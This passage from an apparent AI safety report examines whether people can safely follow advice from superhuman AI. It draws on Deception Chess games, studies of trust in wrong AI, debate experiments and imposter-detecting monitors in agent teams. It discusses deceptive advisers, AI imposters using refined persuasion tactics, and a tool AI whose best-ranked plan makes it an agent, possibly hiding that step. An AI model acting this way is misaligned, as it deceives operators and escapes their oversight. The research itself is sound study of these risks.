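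The liars began by recommending good opening moves. White's first big mistake came at move 17, when Adam suggested a pawn advance and nobody objected much. Zane had overlooked Black's reply, and then recommended a follow-up that made things worse.

At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, supported an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, who was lying, privately agreed that it was the best move, so he made up a warning that the queen would be trapped and suggested that Zane was plotting against Alex. Alex believed him and moved the queen to a safer square. When they checked with an engine after the game, they found that the danger was real and that Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder.

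Komodo then made several simple mistakes. At move 30, Zane recommended pushing a pawn to reach an easily won endgame, but the others found the move suspicious. Alex played something else and won anyway.

After the game, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest one. Aphyer had planned to give almost entirely honest advice, build trust and betray Alex later. He thinks he would probably have succeeded if Komodo had held out for 15 more moves. At around move 27, Adam began recommending a king move that everyone disliked. Adam thought Alex already had almost no trust in him by then. He kept recommending the move, reasoning that an honest adviser would not change his mind just because two probable liars disagreed.

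Alex won because he concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers. He believed every move he played had the support of at least one adviser, and he took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good. He avoided positions that looked risky, even when most advisers recommended them. He could often recognise good moves he would not have thought of himself.

### The second game

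The second player, Max, was new to chess. His advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was honest, and Blake and Henri were liars. The opponent, Komodo 10, was officially rated 1400, which probably overstated its strength. They again had three hours, and the game took a little over two.

Max had trouble with chess notation, which names each square by a letter and a number. At move 15 the advisers told him to advance a pawn to h6, but he advanced a different pawn to g6. Two moves later Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars and moved a knight.

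Max made the decisive mistake at move 22, when he could capture a rook with his knight. Blake told him to take it, but Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Time was running out, and Max took the rook immediately. White captured his queen on the next move and checkmated him at move 34.

Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar, but when he learned there was another, he correctly chose Henri, with 90% confidence. Losing his queen may have helped him identify Blake, but by then it was too late. Max lost by following a liar, although he eventually recognised both, whereas Alex had won while mostly trusting one.

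### Objections and proposed changes

Zane organised only these two games, with different players, advisers and opponents. One win and one loss can't show how often people choose well, or whether Max lost because of the larger skill gap. In the first game, the opponent collapsed before the more trusted liar had tried to do serious damage. The liars were amateurs at chess and deception, and Aphyer thought he had played too badly for the game to reveal much about a superhuman AI.

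Forum members disagreed about whether Max's trouble with notation spoiled the second game. One argued that confusion and lack of time are part of the problem the game is meant to represent, and that good advisers should anticipate a beginner's errors. Three honest advisers would probably have stopped to teach Max the notation. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even if every adviser were honest, so the loss is weak evidence about deception. Zane agreed with the second view, arguing that people asking for help with AI safety would at least know what result they wanted.

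Some games with three honest advisers would help to settle this, because they would show how much players lose through confusion and conflicting suggestions alone. Participants proposed other changes too:

- **A weaker opponent.** If the player would normally win alone, a loss would be strong evidence that the advice did the damage.
- **One adviser with a hidden aim.** The player would play ten games against a program of equal strength, and so would expect to win about five without advice. The total would show whether listening had helped.
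- **Engines for the advisers.** This might favour the honest adviser, since engines are built to find good moves and a liar would have to invent details that could be exposed. But a few uses per game could also help a liar choose the best moment for a betrayal.
- **Separate puzzles.** In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane planned to give players isolated positions with anonymous advice. Each would have one clearly best move that the advisers could find and the player could not. Players could no longer learn whom to trust from earlier moves.

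### Checking takes more skill than following

Max could have carried out Conor's advice at move 22 as easily as Blake's, because he only had to know which piece to move where. But to choose between them, he had to see what White would do next. A person can follow advice without understanding why it is good, but detecting bad advice takes some of that understanding, and usually more as the gap in ability between the advisers and the person grows.

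In the second game, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles. That made it harder for Conor to justify his suggestions. A strong player can nearly always find a principle that supports a bad move, and the reason it fails is often a detail that the beginner can't follow.

The player's own skill may matter as well as the size of the gap. One volunteer predicted that better players would be much harder to deceive, even by advisers the same number of rating points ahead of them, and that a grandmaster would consistently find the liar. Nobody has tested this with Deception Chess.

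A related exercise suggests that fairly strong players can be fooled too. In *AI debate*, Richard Willis, another forum member, wrote an argument about a chess position between two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive. Three readers who described their strength (about 1450 and 1900 on Chess.com, and 2100 on the US Chess Federation's scale) all chose the deceptive AI's move. The strongest called part of the truthful AI's case "total nonsense", although Willis had written what he really thought. The weakest at first preferred the truthful AI's move, but stopped trusting it because the supporting analysis was too long to check. The two moves were close in strength, so the mistake would have made little difference.

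### Questioning the advisers

An operator who can't judge the advice directly can still question the people giving it. Willis tried this with a second position, in which adviser C wanted to move a pawn one square and adviser D wanted to move it two. Readers could ask either of them anything, but the advisers could not comment on each other's answers.

One reader asked both advisers about several continuations. The reader also bluffed, claiming to plan to ignore them and play one of two other moves, to see how they would react. The reader finally trusted D, with 75% confidence. According to an engine, C's move left White ahead by the equivalent of two pawns, and D's left White behind by two. Either of the moves in the bluff would have kept the game level.

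D's move failed because Black could capture a pawn. D had said this capture would lose material for Black, and the reader accepted the claim and tested a different reply. Willis pointed out that asking C about D's claim would have exposed the disagreement, although the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. Cross-questioning therefore works best when the operator knows roughly where the advice might fail, or when the other adviser is free to point it out.

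How sure does an operator need to be before following someone? Let h be the expected result of following an honest adviser, l the result of following a liar, and a the result of acting alone. If the adviser is honest with probability p, following is better than acting alone when

p × h + (1 − p) × l > a, or p > (a − l) / (h − l)

The first row of the table gives estimates of h and a for Alex's game, calculated with the Elo formula from ratings of 850 for Alex, 1250 for Komodo and 1550 for the honest adviser. The estimates assume that anyone who follows a liar's advice loses. The last row is an invented case in which a liar can do 100 times as much harm as an honest adviser does good.

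| Case | Honest adviser (h) | Alone (a) | Liar (l) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's game (expected score) | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0 | 11% |
| Willis's second position (pawns) | +2 | 0 | −2 | 50% |
| Liar who can do great harm | +1 | 0 | −100 | 99% |

Alex had so little chance alone that he would have done better by picking one adviser at random and relaying every move. With a one in three chance of picking the honest one, his expected score would have been about 0.28. The reader's 75% confidence would have been enough in the second position if it had been well founded. In the last case, the operator should act alone unless almost certain which adviser is honest, and no method in these games gave anyone that much certainty.

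### Track records and short-term predictions

A player who can't judge an adviser's next suggestion may still be able to see how the earlier ones turned out. Suppose an adviser has a one in three chance of being honest, and a liar would give noticeably bad advice one time in ten. After 20 suggestions that all worked, the chance that the adviser is honest rises to

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 80%.

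But if a liar would give 20 good suggestions and save the betrayal for later, as Aphyer intended, honest and lying advisers are equally likely to give those suggestions, so the chance stays at one in three no matter how long the good record gets.

Waiting to give bad advice puts a liar at a disadvantage, because the liar has to keep helping in the meantime. Alex may have won partly because Aphyer's good advice had already improved his position. The earlier help protects an operator if the liar needs many bad steps to undo it, but not if one step is enough.

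*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of track records on a larger scale. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and a similar group had got 47% right. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After every conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

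Across the experiments, people who received such feedback followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the good one 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. People tended to rely on a model from the start and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes, rather than gradually coming to trust a helpful one.

The fifth conversation resembled Aphyer's plan, because a model that had been right four times might now argue for a false answer. In the first experiment, this happened to 24 students, and their confidence shifted towards the false answer by an average of 46 points. Among all students whose model had a perfect record, whether its last answer was true or false, the average shift was 45 points. The good record seems to have made the model just as persuasive when it was wrong. But the last question was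 always one the student had felt least sure about, so they had little reason of their own to resist.

Advisers can also build a track record by making predictions that soon come true or fail. Even a beginner can check the claim "if you take the rook, White will take your queen" within a minute. One forum member suggested letting advisers bet on who was winning a position and then playing it out, so that liars would lose their stakes. But a liar can predict the next few moves accurately and mislead the player only about what follows. Blake, for example, was right that Max could win a rook. A track record also doesn't help with plans whose consequences nobody can check.

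### Letting advisers argue with each other

When advisers disagree, the operator learns that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement can be misleading, because honest advisers overlook things too, as Zane did at move 17, and if every adviser is a liar, they can all recommend the same losing move.

AI researchers have studied a formal version of this arrangement, called debate. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the answer that seems right. A liar faces an opponent with enough skill to find the flaw in its argument and a reason to point it out. Researchers usually compare debate with a setup in which a single adviser argues for one answer, true or false, while the judge asks questions.

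*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both arrangements with people judging claims about COVID-19. Some held mainstream views and others were sceptical of the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Its 507 human judges were not experts, and both the debaters and the single adviser were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

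| Judges and arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific topics, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Scientific topics, debate and weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate improved people's answers, but a single adviser did not. This is encouraging for an operator who can hear both sides. However, individual judges in Carro and colleagues' study were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and guessing between the two answers would have been wrong 50% of the time. Combining several people's votes helped more than any one judge's skill would suggest.

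Deception Chess is harder in one respect, because the liars outnumber the honest adviser. It also requires dozens of decisions, and a single bad one can lose the game. A method that gets 70% of separate questions right would get all the steps of a five-step plan right only about 17% of the time, so it would be a poor guide when any mistake is fatal.

An operator could instead have a weaker but trusted AI judge the argument, but this was unreliable in Carro and colleagues' tests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

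### What suspicion costs

People who know that some of their advisers are lying will also turn down good advice, as Alex did when Zane recommended a pawn move at move 30. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better to recommend only moves that didn't look suspicious. A reader suggested that the adviser instead name the best move, admit that it looks like a trap and also offer a safer one.

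*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) measured how much suspicion harms teams made up entirely of AI agents. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess against Stockfish, set to a rating of 2200, by discussing four possible moves each turn and voting on them. In some games, one agent was an imposter who argued for a weak move, using tactics that the researchers had refined over many rounds. In some games, the researchers warned all the agents that there might be an imposter.

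The table shows the median advantage at the end of 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn. A single agent playing alone scored 0.

| Team | No imposter | One skilled imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned | +198 | −284.5 |
| Warned | +46.5 | +145 |

The warning was very useful when there was an imposter, but it took away most of the team's advantage when there wasn't. Honest agents accused one another, and some even accused themselves. If we treat the medians as averages, a warning is worth giving when the chance of an imposter is above about one in four. That figure is rough, since 20 games per case is a small sample and the warned team oddly did better with an imposter than without one.

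Reassurance could also do harm. In games without an imposter or a warning, agents that correctly supported the best move against the majority gave way in the final vote 31% of the time. When a separate detector had reported how likely each teammate was to be an imposter, they gave way 85% of the time. Some agents took the report that nobody looked suspicious as proof that the majority was right.

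Le Mercier and colleagues got the best result against the skilled imposter, +262, by letting the detector expel suspects without telling the other agents anything. The comparison slightly favours this method, because in these games the same agent was the imposter throughout, while in the others the role could pass to a different agent each turn. The detector was a small language model that read the discussion without taking part. It was much weaker than the agents it judged, so spotting a liar does not always require the liar's level of skill.

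However, the detector had to be trained on known liars. The researchers used discussions involving 178 imposter strategies, with the imposter labelled in each discussion, and the detector needed about 20 more labelled examples to adjust to a new kind of attack. An operator can collect such examples only from advisers already caught lying, and an adviser who waits until the decisive step to lie may not have been caught before.

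## Which plans a superintelligent adviser's operator could carry out

Each adviser in the earlier cases was good at some tasks and poor at others. This section considers an adviser that is far better than any human at every kind of thinking, including planning, science and persuasion, and an operator who is willing to follow its advice. No such system exists, so the evidence consists of arguments, thought experiments and simple models.

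The arguments are easier to test on a harmless plan. One example is a school caretaker who has never run a business and wants to build a successful company that makes good, cheap hearing aids. In the first version of this example, the adviser is honest and wants her to succeed.

### Why people might manage almost any plan

Most of a founder's work is made up of steps anyone can perform, such as signing a lease, emailing a supplier or picking one of three job applicants. The adviser can write the email and name the applicant. If the founder reads instructions for an hour a day at 200 words a minute, she takes in 12,000 words a day, or 3 million in a year of 250 working days. That is plenty, because the messages only have to contain the adviser's decisions, not the thinking behind them.

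The operator may not be able to design a circuit or test someone's hearing, but she can hire people who can. The adviser can instruct each of them separately, so a thousand employees can do a thousand different tasks at once without anyone understanding the whole plan. When a supplier goes bankrupt or the operator makes a mistake, the adviser works out what to do next. If a task requires a steadier hand than any person has, the adviser can design a machine to do it and tell people how to build it.

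*David Deutsch's worldview*, a set of notes on the physicist's ideas, summarises his view that people can bring about any change the laws of physics allow, given the right knowledge. This view would extend the argument above to almost any goal. A superhuman adviser could supply much of that knowledge. People could then build tools, use them to build better ones, and continue until they had whatever the plan needs.

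This is a good reason to think a route usually exists. But the route may take decades, and a goal with a deadline can fail for that reason alone.

### Why a written plan is not enough

The operator needs the adviser throughout, because nobody can write down the whole plan at the start. In a comment on the LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares gives the example of a series of biology experiments in which some results would force the scientists to rethink their basic concepts. A complete plan would have to do that rethinking in advance for every possible result, and most of those results would never occur.

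Soares concludes that an oracle asked for a plan to do something very hard in the real world can give only four kinds of answer:

- It found no plan.
- It ran out of memory or time.
- The plan involves running some other reasoning system as events unfold.
- People should report what they observe and ask for one action at a time.

The caretaker's daily advice is of the last kind. Soares thinks that calling the system an "oracle" in that case is falsely reassuring, because the system is steering events. He accepts that some hard problems may have simpler solutions, and that a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

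Other commenters discussed whether a superhuman author could write a book that lets a beginner beat the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen. One thought the author might manage it by finding moves that leave Carlsen only one sensible reply each time. Another calculated the odds, assuming that the beginner could memorise 1,000 moves perfectly. Even if each reply in a 40-move line were 98% predictable, the game would follow the book to the end only 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% of the time. Real openings are much less predictable. In one promising line, Black makes the expected replies for the first six moves in only about 20% of games.

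The first commenter gave up on forcing moves but still thought a perfect book might teach new concepts that make chess much easier. Kellin Pelrine's memorised plan worked against Go programs because they had a weakness that stayed the same throughout the game, but a business competitor that keeps losing customers will usually change what it does.

### What could hold the operator back

Even with live advice, the company can't grow faster than it can test its products and get permission to sell them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled how such delays affect the advantage of greater intelligence. Simulated agents make progress by testing ideas, many of which lead nowhere. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas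 are useful, the chance that its next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk compares an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) with a superintelligent one (β = 0.9). If half the ideas are useful, their chances of making progress are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent progresses 1.7 times as fast. If only one idea in 100 is useful, the chances are 0.109 and 0.901, and the superintelligent agent progresses 8.3 times as fast. The ratio of their speeds cannot exceed 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

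In a digital setting, where tests were quick, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When some steps also needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. To see why, suppose a good planner needs 10 days of testing and an ordinary one needs 90. If both must also wait 35 days for permits, the totals are 45 and 125 days, and the good planner's advantage falls from 9 times to 2.8 times.

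Slow physical tests, by contrast, delayed both agents in proportion, so the superintelligent one kept its advantage and finished 8.9 times as fast. But even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. If patients have to wear each new hearing aid for three months, the caretaker will need fewer trials than her rivals, but each trial will take just as long.

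The model probably understates what a superintelligent adviser could do. The ceiling of 9 follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as skill in choosing among the available ideas. An adviser might also have ideas that nobody else would, or learn by reasoning alone what others learn from a trial, but the simulation includes neither ability.

An AI acting alone would also have to wait for trials and permits, so the operator's only disadvantage in speed is the time she adds. If she takes a day to act on the result of a three-month trial, she adds about 1% to the wait. If she has to approve a million price changes at ten seconds each, she needs nearly four months without sleep.

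Delays can also multiply when the advice itself requires human decisions. In a discussion beneath Arbital's online reference entry *Task-directed AGI*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that human effort can grow exponentially if people must take part in every medium- or long-term decision, and each decision requires consulting other AI systems that also need human decisions. He would have the AI predict what the person would say and ask only occasionally. That would save time, but the AI would then be acting by itself for most of the day.

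The caretaker may also leave things out of her reports, such as a customer's wince, though recordings could fill many of these gaps if customers agreed to be recorded. She can hire people with most of the skills she lacks, but a new manufacturing method may need tacit knowledge that no one has yet, which her staff would have to develop through practice.

The operator also lacks the authority for some steps. For example, she can apply for permission to sell a medical device, but only a regulator can grant it. An AI acting by itself would need the same permission and would have less legal authority than she does, since it couldn't own the company or sign a contract in its own name.

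Other people will react to what the operator does. If three of her competitors get equally good advisers, at most one of the four companies can lead the market, however well everyone follows the advice. Customers and employees may also refuse to deal with someone who repeats a computer's words. An AI acting openly by itself would probably meet at least as much resistance.

Finally, the operator may refuse steps that look wrong to her. The adviser might tell her to turn down a large investment, withdraw her best-selling product or hire someone who did badly at the interview. If the plan has 50 such steps and she independently has a 95% chance of accepting each, she will accept them all only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of the time. The adviser can make refusals less likely by explaining its reasons or choosing a less surprising plan, and it can work around a refusal when one happens. She should refuse some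 steps even if she could easily carry them out, such as hiding a bad test result from patients.

### Sorting plans by the responses they need

How much of a plan people can carry out depends largely on how quickly they must make each response and whether a rule fixed in advance can determine it.

| What the plan needs | What can provide it | Example from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that can wait for minutes or longer | People following live advice | Hiring staff, negotiating with a supplier |
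| Fast or precise actions that follow a fixed rule | A tool that the adviser designs and people build | Processing sound inside the hearing aid |
| Fast decisions that need fresh judgement | An AI that acts by itself | Defending the company's computers against an attack that changes every second |

Whether people can carry out a plan also depends on how many decisions it requires. Two hundred people could relay the adviser's side of 200 phone calls with customers, but a million simultaneous calls would need an AI to speak to customers directly.

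People can sometimes avoid the last row by choosing another route to the same goal. For example, the company could disconnect its design computers from the internet so that nobody has to defend them second by second. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* suggests that this is possible in principle for any plan to build a powerful AI and leave the problem to it. People would directly do whatever the AI would have done, but their plan might be enormously complicated. Avoiding the AI may add the most complexity when the problem is hard.

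### When the best plan is to let the AI act

An adviser that ranks plans only by how well they would work might put one of these AI-run plans first, even when people could manage without it. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines a tool AI that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal using its controller's money, energy, influence and other resources. The best plans use those resources most effectively. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is better at most things than anything else the controller has. So for almost any goal, the best plan the AI could find is to turn it into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

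The operator might not recognise a plan that would turn the AI into an agent. The plan could be a long series of steps with that side effect, or it could have people copy the AI's software into a system built to act. It could also lead people to consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends, which Armstrong describes as an indirect way of making it an agent. Depending on what its designers have programmed it to prefer, the AI might have reason to hide this part of the plan.

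The caretaker can relay perhaps 50 decisions a day, while the adviser could make 50,000. The highest-ranked plan for her company could therefore begin with her giving the adviser control of the bank account and email, much as Andon Labs did with Luna.

One commenter objected that an AI told to "do x and stop" would not create an agent that carries on, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that an AI told to suggest a plan and stop can obey perfectly and still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. The commenter also pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps ranks only routes, while Armstrong's argument applies to a system that can consider plans involving itself. Another commenter identified this ability as the likely point where tools begin to become agents.

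Armstrong accepts that the argument is easiest to prove in a toy example and that how far it applies to real systems is still an open question. The argument also depends on what the ranking measures. If the caretaker wants only profit, handing over control may rank highest. If she also wants to remain in charge, or worries about mistakes she wouldn't notice, she can ask for the best plan in which she makes every payment herself.

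If the operator hands over the accounts on the AI adviser's recommendation, she is following advice in doing so, but from then on the AI is acting as an agent. Before the handover, no money moves unless she acts, so she can stop the plan by doing nothing. Afterwards, payments go out unless she intervenes, and she may hear about them only later. A soldering machine also works without her, but her engineers can know what it will do before they switch it on, whereas the AI will keep making decisions that nobody settled beforehand.

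Constant consultation is harder to classify. If the operator relays every instruction without thinking, her company acts much as it would if the AI ran it directly, apart from the delay. She can still stop at any moment, but that protects her only if she would notice a reason to stop.

### Danger in the plan itself

So far, the adviser has wanted the caretaker to succeed in the way she intends. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the plan could be dangerous even if the AI only answers questions and a human does everything else. The forum member Raemon wrote the piece as a partly fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth.

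Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that would work involve gathering resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of gathering power harm people, because a plan has to get many details right to respect everything people value, and the request for a cure doesn't mention them. At this point no one has acted, so the danger comes from the search for an effective plan. It is the same whether an AI or a willing person then carries the plan out. (Wentworth calls the underlying pattern "consequentialism", meaning that a system chooses actions for their results. He doesn't mean the moral theory of that name.)

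If Wentworth is right, an operator who faithfully follows the advice offers no protection. Even ordinary goals can have bad solutions. For example, one commenter suggested that the easiest way to found a billion-dollar company is probably to build a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation.

People could try to read the plans and reject the harmful ones. Raemon doubts that people could recognise every harmful plan, and expects them to read a great many plans before finding a good one. The commenters disagreed about how serious this is. If a check wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million, and there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, about 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. With the same check and 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans pass for each good one.

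A defender of checking replied that people can combine several checks. If the checks were independent, nine of that quality would pass only one harmful plan for every 10,000 good ones, even in the second case. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a plan that fools one careful reader will often fool the next.

Another proposal was to train an AI to imitate people's judgements of plans and use it to search for plans they would approve. If only one plan in 100 million is good and a person needs ten hours to judge each, finding one good example would take more than 100,000 years. A supporter of the proposal answered that people could also say which of two bad plans is better, so the search could improve before it found a good one.

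These figures assume the adviser picks plans from a vast list based only on whether they work. A real adviser's training would make some kinds of plan far more likely than others. Several commenters also noted that there is no neutral way to say what "most" plans are like, because the answer depends on how much weight each plan gets. The argument is a good reason not to assume that an effective plan is harmless, but it doesn't give the probability of harm.

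Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it fails for chess, because chess programs win without hurting anyone. Ngo guessed that it would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers. He hopes that the first AI able to do a task that matters greatly for safety will be much better at science than at gaining power.

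Founding a company is a harder case than chess or mathematics because it involves outwitting people. One commenter thought that a program that only traded shares might safely build a billion-dollar business, but that beating established competitors with a real product would probably require a dangerous system. Responding to a similar claim, Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure where it begins.

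### Asking for plans within limits

Chess programs are safe largely because they consider only chess moves. A commenter on Raemon's post imagined an adviser that could recommend anything to help someone beat a grandmaster. It might tell the player to ask about the grandmaster's trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that someone knows about his affair there, and lose on purpose.

Restricting the form of the answer can rule out most such plans. Another commenter compared two ways of asking for a cancer treatment. If the answer must be a chemical mixture to inject into the patient, a mixture that gains power over society would need to contain something like intelligent microscopic robots. A search is much less likely to find that than a drug, because it is far more complicated. If the answer is a program to run on a server, the program must gain some influence over people to treat anyone,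 and gaining more is a small further step.

By this reasoning, an adviser is less safe when a human will carry out its plans than when it only answers a narrow question. The caretaker can call almost anyone and buy, sign or build almost anything, so the adviser has nearly as many options as if it could act by itself. She would be safer asking for a circuit diagram than for a complete strategy, but she would lose much of the help she wanted, because a diagram wouldn't help her find customers.

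Arbital describes a different limit, on the size of the task. A "task-directed" AI receives orders that it can complete with a bounded amount of effort, and it gains nothing by doing more. If asked to paint one car pink, it paints only one. It can check with the user before and during the work, and it tries to affect the rest of the world as little as possible. The caretaker could ask for a plan to sell 10,000 hearing aids in two years, within the law and on a fixed budget, instead of the plan most likely to make her company succeed.

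Researchers don't yet know how to build all of this reliably. Arbital lists low impact and knowing when to ask the user among the open problems. A careless definition of low impact could lead to extreme plans, because an AI might try to reduce its effects on the world without limit. Arbital estimates that aiming for bounded tasks would turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. It also warns that users will be continually tempted to misuse an AI that obeys a series of orders.

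### Checking a plan before acting on it

Limits help less if the operator can't tell whether a plan respects them. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that people will be unable to check plans for "pivotal" acts, those big enough to save the world from dangerous AI. If people already knew how to perform such an act, they would not need the AI. A plan that works must therefore use facts they don't know, and without those facts they can't predict all of its effects. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in the relevant field.

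Yudkowsky illustrates this with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for one could not have seen why it would blow cold air, because they lacked the physics. He thinks people understand human minds just as poorly today, so a superintelligence could influence them by methods that would make no sense to them even if they saw the whole plan.

The example also shows that people may be able to carry out a plan without being able to check it fully. With the right materials and tools, medieval craftsmen could have built the machine from the adviser's instructions, switched it on and felt the cold air, without learning any physics. A trial like this works when the result comes quickly and failure does little damage. The craftsmen could not have learned from it whether the refrigerant would damage the atmosphere decades later, and a trial is useless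 for a plan that cannot be retried after it fails.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, disagrees with Yudkowsky about how hard checking is. He says that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a result is "much, much easier" than producing it. The caretaker couldn't design a hearing aid, but she can find out whether one works by asking people to wear it. Christiano also doubts that an AI's knowledge will be as alien as Yudkowsky expects. It may understand much the same things as people, somewhat better or faster, and it may gain most of its scientific knowledge by methods that human scientists would recognise. He adds that many smaller contributions could reduce the danger, so everything doesn't have to depend on one pivotal act.

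Wentworth takes Yudkowsky's side here. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that if he researched almost any of his purchases in depth, such as his fridge, chair or keyboard, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He can easily check that a chair holds his weight, but when his neck hurts, it takes him some time to work out that the position of the chair, desk and screen is to blame. Buyers choose by what they notice, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the rest.

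Wentworth also thinks the comparison with mathematics misleads people. A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but it belongs to a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, and "Which fridge is best for me in the long run?" isn't in that class. He couldn't check even a mathematical proof that one fridge is best, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to judge its assumptions.

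Several readers replied that Wentworth had answered a different claim, because checking can be easier than producing without being easy. On their view, a hidden flaw in a fridge counts against Christiano only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than finding the flaw. They also argued that someone who buys a chair is still better off than someone who has to make one. Wentworth answered that if an AI is safe only when it has some property that people can't check, being able to check all the others doesn't help.

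Both sides seem to be right about different plans. Relying on an adviser can be worthwhile even when the operator misses some flaws, as long as those flaws only make the result a little worse. If one missed flaw could be fatal, it helps little that checking a plan is easier than making one. The problem is worse when flaws take a long time to appear. One reader listed promising technologies, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose problems became clear only after people had built and sold them, and some of those problems took decades to appear.

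Computers can extend what people are able to check. A mathematical proof may be too long for anyone to read, but if it is written in Lean, a language made for this purpose, a computer can check every step. A superhuman adviser could likewise deliver a circuit design with a proof that it meets an exact specification, such as using less than two milliwatts. The method fails when no one can write an exact specification, as with the goal of making customers' lives better.

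### Goals that human concepts don't fit

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks that operators of a superintelligent adviser would have this difficulty with the goal as a whole. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that such an AI would probably have options that no human could have thought of and that don't fit our concepts well. He can't give a direct example, because any option he described would be one a human had thought of. So he imagines humans who serve ants and writes short memoirs for them.

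In one scenario, humans do what ants understand and want. They build bridges and kill anteaters. When a disease strikes, the humans do nothing, because nobody has told them to study diseases. In another scenario, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the ants. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

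One memoir describes humans who may only give advice to ants. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, although some ants can't escape a predator even when they know its location. They can't explain infectious disease, and when a fungus spreads through the colonies, the ants can do nothing about it.

Human operators would be in a better position than these ants, because they can follow instructions they don't understand. Ants have neither the language nor the bodies to make an antifungal drug, but people could mix chemicals step by step and cure a disease that no human can explain. The memoir therefore applies more to operators who insist on understanding each action than to those willing to act without understanding.

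Even if a human relayed the advice perfectly, the goal would still be hard to state. In a later memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. The council decides that some ants should travel close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The members disagree about whether ants would want this, and no ant can settle the question. Conitzer doubts that it has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would have to be a very different creature.

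Deutsch's view is a reason to resist the comparison. According to Nautilus, he argues that humans have tremendous power to build explanations that match objective truths about nature. *David Deutsch's worldview* attributes to him the stronger claim that human explanation is universal. If nothing is beyond human understanding in principle, a patient adviser could eventually explain every option.

Conitzer considers a similar possibility, that with enough effort and help, people could still usefully weigh in on an AI's decisions. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum theory after a century. Even if Deutsch is right, an explanation that takes several generations to learn would come too late for an operator who has to choose this year.

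How much this matters depends on the goal. The caretaker can say quite well what she wants from a hearing aid: clear sound, a low price and a comfortable fit. Someone who asks a superintelligent adviser for the best possible future for humanity is much more like an ant, because the request covers options they could not describe or compare. People could pursue only the goals they understand, but they would then miss out on any others. Conitzer thinks that might be acceptable, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

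## Proposals to keep powerful AI advisory

Several writers have proposed building very capable AI that only gives advice, so that people get its help without letting it act. A person can then refuse any step, actions happen at human speed, and a human is responsible for them. These protections depend partly on the operator, and they are weakest when the operator approves every step.

### When the operator always agrees

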